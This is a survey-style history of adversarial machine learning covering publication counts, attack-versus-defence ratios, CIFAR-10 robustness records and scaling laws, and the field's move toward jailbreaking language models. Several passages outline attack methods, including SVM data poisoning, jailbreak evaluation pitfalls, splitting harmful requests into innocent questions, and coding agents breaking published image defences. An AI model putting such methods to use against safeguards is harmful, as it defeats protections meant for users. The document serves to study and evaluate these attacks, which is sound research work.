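$N$ is the number of papers and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. If "perturbation" occurs in one paper in a hundred and "model" in four out of five, one "perturbation" counts for about twenty times as much as one "model". A linear classifier adds up the evidence and turns the total into a probability. The design is similar to that of the maximum entropy spam filter that Lowd and Meek evaded in 2005, though few people have a reason to fool this classifier into listing a paper.

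The classifier ranked one of Carlini's entries above an outside paper in 99.8% of pairs drawn from papers held back from training. The list includes every paper that scored 40% or more, so some probably don't belong.

The August entries on Waseda University's list also cover much more than altered pictures. They include papers on traffic signs, aerial photographs, malware, network intrusion and time series. Others deal with attacks that poison the documents a chatbot consults, or with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to break its rules. One entry, with a score of 73%, uses machine learning to detect ordinary attacks on websites. Carlini's own list probably has a similar mixture, since the classifier learned from it. The combined total of 16,503 therefore covers adversarial machine learning in a broad sense.

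Toner and Acharya (2022) give a narrower count in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used a map of science that groups papers by citation links, then read samples from the promising groups. The largest group on robustness had 4,406 papers, about 96% of them relevant, and dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples. Two smaller groups, with 967 and 781 papers, combined adversarial examples with poisoning and software testing. The three groups contained almost no papers from before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017, the year of PGD training and the NIPS contest.

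The method partly explains why the map shows no papers in this group before 2014. A map based on citations separates papers that don't cite each other, and the December 2013 paper cited none of the work on spam and malware. Much of that work may be in another group. The method is less likely to explain the rapid growth in 2017.

### Growth by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counts English-language articles from journals, conferences and preprint servers. For 2019 to 2024, it found 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning with at least one author in China, 27% of the world total, and 6,064 with at least one in the United States, 18%. An article with authors in both countries counts for both. These shares imply about 33,000 articles worldwide, more than twice as many as on Carlini's list.

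Chinese output rose by 105% over the period, while American output fell by 9%. In Toner and Acharya's groups, American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones in 2020. American articles are still cited more on average, 43.3 times against 25.9, but China also has more articles in the most-cited tenth, 1,084 to 854. Nine of the ten most productive organisations are Chinese, and the tenth is in Singapore.

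The table compares the growth figures with those for ETO's computer vision count and its count of all AI research.

| Growth in articles, 2019 to 2024 | Adversarial machine learning | Computer vision | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 105% | 101% | 119% |
| United States | −9% | 25% | 35% |
| India | 395% | 164% | 212% |
| United Kingdom | 23% | 37% | 48% |
| South Korea | 64% | 74% | 87% |
| Germany | −13% | 46% | 43% |
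| Canada | 42% | 24% | 43% |
| Japan | 12% | 22% | 14% |

India is the only country in the table where adversarial machine learning clearly grew faster than AI research as a whole. In China the two grew at about the same rate, and in the United States adversarial machine learning's share of AI articles fell by about a third.

ETO's *Documentation* warns that data for recent years are incomplete, that many Chinese journals are missing, and that software assigns articles to subjects, sometimes wrongly. Missing articles from 2024 would lower all three columns, so they are unlikely to explain why American output fell in the first column and rose in the other two. A shift in research topics might explain it. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles on large language models grew by 886% over the same years, to more than 130,000 in total. Some American researchers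 who used to attack image classifiers may now attack chatbots, and if the software assigns their new papers only to language models, part of the decline is due to how papers are classified.

### Whether architecture research was displaced

If adversarial research displaced work on architecture, its share of vision papers should have risen while architecture's share fell. No source found for this history measures either share directly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, but it treats computer vision as one of five subfields and does not separate papers on architecture from papers on attacks.

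ETO's totals imply that about 574,000 articles on computer vision were published between 2019 and 2024. Even if all 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning had been about images, they would equal less than 6% of that number. A field that small can't have drawn most vision researchers away from other work.

Machine learning as a whole was also growing fast. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 survey of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, as NIPS is now called), counts 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about twice the average for those seven years. The continuation of Carlini's list is currently adding papers at a rate only about a third above the average for Carlini's last six years. The comparison is loose, because Carlini's list and its continuation count preprints rather than accepted papers and select them differently,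 but it doesn't support the idea that adversarial research was still growing faster than the rest of machine learning.

The same survey counts 298 papers on adversarial robustness. This small total covers only papers that a language model had classed as work on the safety of advanced AI. Ordinary work on image classifiers would more naturally fall under the survey's separate class for reliability. Within the safety class, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023.

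The architectures are better evidence, because researchers kept introducing new ones. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford introduced VGG, which uses only filters of 3 by 3 pixels and stacks many layers of them. A stack of three such layers covers the same area as one layer of 7-by-7 filters. If each layer has $C$ input and $C$ output feature maps, the three layers need $3 \times 9C^2 = 27C^2$ weights and the single layer needs $49C^2$. The stack also applies the rectifier three times instead of once, so it can represent more complicated patterns.

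Simply adding layers soon stopped working. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found in 2015 that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on its own training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. Their residual network, or ResNet, adds each block's input $x$ to its output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

If the block isn't useful, training can push $F$ towards zero, so the block passes its input along unchanged. The sum also gives the gradient a direct route back to the early layers. With this change they trained networks of 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

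The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, dropped most of the convolutional design. For each of the 196 patches in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. With these lists as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, a layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The better one patch's query matches another's key, the more of the other patch's value goes into the first patch's new description. A patch can therefore draw on the opposite corner of the picture in the very first layer. Nothing in the design tells the network that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it has to learn this from data. After training on ImageNet alone it did slightly worse than ResNets of similar size, and after training on 300 million pictures it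 matched or beat them.

Convolutional networks then became competitive again. The two strongest networks Reznik and colleagues tested are Swin, a 2021 transformer that compares patches only within small windows, and ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many of the transformer's design choices. ConvNeXt's designers also found that a newer training recipe alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. By then it was hard to tell how much of a gain came from architecture and how much from training.

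Some researchers worked on both architecture and adversarial machine learning. Szegedy led the design of GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2014, and at the end of that year he helped write the FGSM paper, which included an attack on GoogLeNet. Each new architecture also gives attackers a new target. The August 2026 list includes a robustness benchmark for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (a recent alternative to the usual layers) and a survey of attacks that slow down vision transformers.

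Research into what a network's units represent, the third interest of 2013, also grew. Toner and Acharya found two groups of interpretability papers, with 3,521 and 1,483 papers, in which Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet paper was by far the most cited. This evidence suggests that adversarial machine learning grew alongside the older kinds of vision research rather than replacing them. Its clearer effect was on how people judged networks, since high accuracy on ordinary test images was no longer enough to show that a network was good.

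### Workshops, funding and standards

Security researchers had set up venues for the subject before image researchers took it up. Tekeste and colleagues point to the AISec workshop, which has met alongside a large computer security conference since 2008, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a 2013 seminar on machine learning and security at Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany. The subject got its own conference in 2023, when the engineering society IEEE held the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

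The US Department of Defense also funded the field. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, because most existing defences had been built against a particular attack and failed against later ones. The programme also paid for shared testing software, such as the Armory platform, so that teams could evaluate defences under the same conditions.

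Standards bodies worked mostly on terminology. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the kind of learning method, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Much of this extends the three axes that Barreno's group proposed for spam filters in 2006. The newer document also covers chatbots and includes a glossary, and it is meant to give later standards a common language. Its co-author Hyrum Anderson had also worked on the 2022 study that found little sign of real attackers using gradients.

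The poisoning paper of 2012 that won Biggio, Nelson and Laskov the ICML award in 2022 asked how an attacker could do the most damage to a support vector machine by adding a single training example $x_c$:

$$\max_{x_c} \sum_k \ell\big(y_k, f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with the extra example, and the sum is its loss on separate validation examples. This loss is hard to maximise because moving $x_c$ changes the trained classifier. But a support vector machine's optimal solution satisfies known equations, which the attacker can use to calculate how the solution shifts when $x_c$ moves a little. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss and move $x_c$ in the direction that increases it.

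According to AIhub, the committee judged that the paper had started the thorough study of the problem. Biggio recalled in his talk that earlier attacks of this kind had targeted simple models, and that his group had wanted to try something closer to the state of the art. Le and colleagues' work on the network with the face unit received one of the two honourable mentions.

### Attack papers and defence papers

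The field has also grown unevenly between attacks and defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 survey papers on AI security and privacy from leading security venues and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defences. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio varied widely depending on where the papers were published.

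| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

Zhang attributes the high figures for vision to the influence of adversarial examples, which made attacks a standard way to test a model, while it was hard for defences to remain credible. The history of broken defences fits that explanation, but the sample is weak evidence for it. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect the work cited in the surveys, which may differ from what the field produced.

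Two of the 16 surveys have an especially large effect on the ratio of attack papers to defence papers. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 surveys together cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Without the survey of black-box attacks the ratio drops to 1.10, and without the survey of certified robustness it rises to 1.92.

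The same two surveys could also explain much of the difference between conferences, if black-box attacks on images tend to appear at vision conferences and robustness proofs at NeurIPS and ICML. Some ratios may also be based on very few papers, since ECCV's 17.00 could mean 17 attack papers and one defence paper.

The ratio of attacks to defences also depends on how work is labelled. Zhang counts tools that help people hide from face recognition as attacks, because they defeat a classifier, although their users would call them a defence. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. On average, these had 2.15 attacks for every defence, but the individual ratios ranged from about 0.3 to 5.1. The survey closest to the work on image classifiers, by Serban, Poll and Visser, covers adversarial examples in object recognition and cites 27 attack papers and 45 defence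 papers.

Zhang's account of the incentives doesn't depend on the exact ratio. To publish an attack, a researcher needs to show that one system fails once, perhaps under favourable conditions. A defence has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without reducing accuracy or speed much. Every new product also gives attackers a new target. A company that protects its own model has little reason to publish its method, while outsiders who break the model can publish immediately.

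Work on image classifiers supports this. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in a single paper in 2020. In a count like Zhang's, that would be one attack paper against thirteen defence papers, so a literature can contain many defences even if very few of them work.

Zhang takes seriously the view that attacks should come first. A field that doesn't yet know how its systems fail can't defend them well, and premature defences may inspire false confidence. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people feared, as one of the 16 surveys did for attacks that reconstruct training data from gradients. Zhang accepts this view for new subjects but thinks it no longer applies to adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years. An imbalance that belonged to an early stage should have shrunk as the field matured, but this one opened around 2016 and was widest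 in 2021.

That reply relies on the same 16 surveys, so it has the same bias. Zhang already treats the narrowing after 2022 as an artefact, because surveys take time to write and cite few recent papers. Researchers also have a reason to keep publishing attacks on a well-studied problem, because somebody has to test every new defence. The argument for more defence research is strongest where the attacks are well understood and the remaining work is engineering. Zhang grants that such work may happen mostly inside companies, where a count of papers would miss it.

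## 2020 to 2026: progress on images and the turn to language models

The most popular test for defences has hardly changed since 2017. It uses CIFAR-10 images and an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The best robust accuracy on this test rose from 44% in 2018 to almost 74% in 2024. Nobody has added a better result to the main leaderboard since, and much of the field now works on language models.

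### Thirty points in six years

For each network, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The table shows some of the main steps.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry's group) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
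| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

A WideResNet is a ResNet with more feature maps in each layer. The first number in its name is the number of layers, and the second is how many times wider it is than the standard design. The 2018 network scores a little lower here than in its own paper because AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD.

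Five of the rows describe the same architecture, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the training images contributed. Extra photographs raised the architecture's robust accuracy by almost nine points. Large numbers of generated images, made by a second network trained to imitate CIFAR-10's pictures, helped about as much. A better generator then added more than four points with half as many images. Training methods also differed between the papers, so some of these gains may have other causes.

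Larger networks helped too, as long as they had enough training images. With 100 million generated images, an 18-layer ResNet reached 58.5%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%. With no extra images, a WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.8% and the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 reached only 57.1%.

*VanillaBench*, a study from July 2026, names a different network as the most robust, the 2024 record holder with an extra component called MeanSparse. It reports 93.6% clean accuracy for this network and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack using BPDA, the 2018 trick for getting past steps with unhelpful gradients, reduced the robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. According to RobustBench, a network with MeanSparse fell there from 44.78%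 to 42.25%, while the version without it stayed at 42.66%.

The newest model that *VanillaBench* found on the leaderboard dates from 2024. A leaderboard includes only submitted models, so the record may have stood because few people were still trying to beat it. Researchers had also predicted that further gains would be very expensive.

### What more computing power would buy

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computation:

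$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

By this formula, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, enough to raise it from 60% to 61.4%. The use of generated images, the choice of training loss and the number of weights were the best predictors of a network's robustness. But the study used a single set of a million generated images, so its curve gives little evidence about the effect of using more or better images.

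Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the images as well. They made seven collections of differing quality and trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights. For perfect generated images, their formula for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however much anyone spends. Poorer images make $E$ larger.

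Judging by the formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.6%, almost a point higher. With more computation, they trained a network that scored 73.7%, which is still the highest score in the table.

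Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Their best network had needed a little over $10^{21}$. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends a curve across more than eight powers of ten, but the computation would be impractical even if the estimate were far off. They concluded that progress needs better training methods and architectures.

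To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, they examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Three members of the team classified the altered pictures with an average accuracy of about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. Using these answers and some from GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer matched their labels. Some had become a blur. In 39% of the 727, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the people classifying them made the same mistake as the network.

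Assuming people would classify all the remaining test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. The match may be partly luck, because an attack on a different network would have produced different pictures. Three people from the research team are also a very small sample.

The result still exposes a flaw in the test. Goodfellow had defended the limit on pixel changes as a way to ensure the label stays correct, but a limit of 8 grey levels doesn't do that for about 7% of CIFAR-10's test pictures. The flaw mattered less in 2018, when a faint pattern that means nothing to a person could fool most networks, but attacks on robust networks have to change what the picture shows. Without the 727 pictures, the best network scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%, so the flaw doesn't cause most of the gap between them.

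### A geometric account of the remaining gap

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to explain the gap by measuring how much of the space of possible pictures a network calls "cat". They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% sure that it saw a cat. After doing this many times, they calculated the number of dimensions in which the results varied:

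$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions, but even the best had far more than real photographs.

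The measurement is partly a measure of robustness itself. If a tiny change can make a network classify any patch of noise as a cat, then images made this way will vary about as much as the original noise. One would then expect the number of dimensions to correlate with robustness even if it had no effect on robustness.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The best robust networks of 2024 were both more robust and more accurate on unaltered pictures than those of 2018. Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in an invented task, but that conflict has not prevented progress on both. Papers on defences still rarely report how many more mistakes a robust network makes on unaltered pictures than other networks do.

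*VanillaBench* calculates this difference for 186 robust models from four RobustBench tables by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each robust one. The next table gives the average difference from the best ordinary model on record and from an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Difference from best model | Difference from matched architecture |
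|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 points | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 points | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 points | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

Someone who chooses an adversarially trained model for a product gives up the larger amount of accuracy, because the alternative is the best ordinary model available. Part of that loss comes from using an older or smaller architecture. The matched comparison comes closer to measuring the loss from adversarial training itself, which on CIFAR-10 is a little under two thirds of the total.

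Some of the matches are poor. For 94 of the 184 matched models, *VanillaBench* used a related architecture because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the right one. The CIFAR-100 figure also seems to contain a mistake. The leading model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated difference of −20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the stand-in architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The average difference for the ten CIFAR-100 models with exact matches is 14.0 points. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the 8.5-point difference there is the most reliable of the matched figures.

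On CIFAR-10, even comparisons between closely matched robust and ordinary networks may understate how much robust training reduces accuracy. Several of the best robust networks were trained on millions of generated images, while the published accuracy of their ordinary counterparts generally comes from training without them.

### Language models that attack image defences

The shortage of experts who could test defences had been a problem since 2018, and language models that write and run code might ease it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well such models could break published image defences without help. They chose 211 varied defences with public code but could run the code from only 46 papers, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Those papers provided 51 working implementations. They added 24 defences from an online course,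 rewritten to be easy to read.

An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, and are the latest published scores. Carlini's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved so much since then that these scores are probably a poor guide to what current agents could do.

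A failed attack in this test isn't evidence that the defence is sound. In the first version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early release of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that the old release didn't have. A successful attack doesn't prove that the original defence is flawed either, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues sometimes had to run simplified versions or guess at settings.

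### Why researchers moved to language models

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the public a system that would attempt almost any task described in words. Users soon found prompts that made such systems break their rules, and companies began connecting them to email, websites and other software. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that language models have much greater potential for harm than earlier models because they can do more and are so widely available.

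These attacks can also benefit the attacker, unlike those in the image tests. An attacker might get a language model to help with a crime or forward a stranger's private messages, whereas nobody gains anything when a network mistakes a small picture of a frog for a ship. Gilmer's group had complained in 2018 that researchers couldn't name a realistic attacker for their standard test, but it was easy to name one for language models.

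Meanwhile, progress on CIFAR-10 had come to depend on large amounts of computing power. It is hard to say how much this pushed researchers away, since they may have changed subjects because the new one was more interesting.

### A pixel budget and "harmful" text

Carlini and Tramèr, two of the people who had broken the most image defences, think the move to large language models (LLMs) has made the field's difficulties worse. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), they and their coauthors Rando and Zhang argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper circulated in 2025 and appeared at ICML the following year.

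An attack on a CIFAR-10 network succeeds if the network misclassifies the altered picture and the change stays within the pixel budget. A computer can check both conditions instantly, and two laboratories will always get the same answer. The usual aim of an attack on a language model is to make it produce "harmful" text, which has no formal definition. People disagree about what is harmful, and even when they agree that a set of dangerous instructions would be harmful, a non-expert often can't tell whether the instructions would work.

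Research on language models has also dropped the limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Image research uses a pixel budget because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. A language model should never give certain kinds of help, whatever the user writes, so researchers let the attacker write anything, and in some studies even retrain the model. But having no limit makes some attacks trivial. For example, a user can paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which meets the definition of success but reveals no new weakness.

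The problems are harder to solve because text comes in separate units. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss rises, but there is no slightly different version of a word. Gradients are therefore much less useful, and skilled people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. Without a good equivalent of training against PGD, developers mostly train language models against attacks they already know about. They also can't rely on proofs like those for randomised smoothing, which guarantee an answer within a stated distance of the input, because the new attacks have no such limit.

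Schwinn and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions independently, point out that researchers have also lost a useful check. An attacker who can change a picture without limit must succeed, so a defence that still seems to work is hiding its gradients. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the text, so a failed attack doesn't tell researchers whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

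Evaluation has become harder because somebody has to read the answers. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, which may count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, it can get an almost perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so researchers also have to measure helpfulness, and no single test set covers everything people use language models for. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which can make recent results impossible to repeat.

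*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an effort to standardise such tests, reports that its developers could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. It also notes that papers define success differently, which can produce very different rates for the same attack.

Rando and colleagues find the same pattern in other areas, including unlearning. The term once meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the model matched one that had never seen it. Exact methods existed for doing this. For language models, unlearning often means removing a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter books. A model can learn the plots from reviews and encyclopedia articles without seeing the books, so nobody can list all the examples to remove.

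### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own argument. One is that the field is finally working on real security problems. According to this objection, the older problems were easier to define because they were artificial, and researchers could invent similar exercises for language models, for instance by limiting an attack to a fixed number of words. Rando and colleagues accept much of this. They see value in showing that a real product is open to attack even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. But they want researchers to state whether a paper is about security or scientific understanding, and they recommend small, formal problems for the second purpose. They argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving the larger ones.

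Other researchers think that attacks on language models may be easier to stop than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier has to label cats as "cat" and avoid using that label for anything else, whereas a language model only has to never give certain answers. Detecting and interrupting the internal activity that precedes such an answer might be enough. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, and that a user can collect it through a series of innocent questions. They also point out that several earlier detectors for adversarial images examined a network's inner layers and failed against attackers who knew about them.

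Companies may not need a robust model if they surround it with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system whose parts are secret, and that secrecy has hidden serious weaknesses in other areas of computer security.

The most important objection to Rando and colleagues' title is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They think this is probably true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that a determined attacker can still break most models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also found that the evidence did not settle whether larger models are safer. It warned against drawing conclusions from experiments that hold computing power fixed, since attackers can use more of it too.

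Some later evidence supports the objection. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no method that worked generally against either for less than an estimated $14,000.

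A difference of more than a hundredfold under identical conditions is hard to dismiss as a matter of definition. A price also limits the attacker in a way that makes sense for text, unlike a pixel budget. But like robust accuracy, it depends on the attacks the testers thought of, and a cleverer attacker may find a cheaper one.
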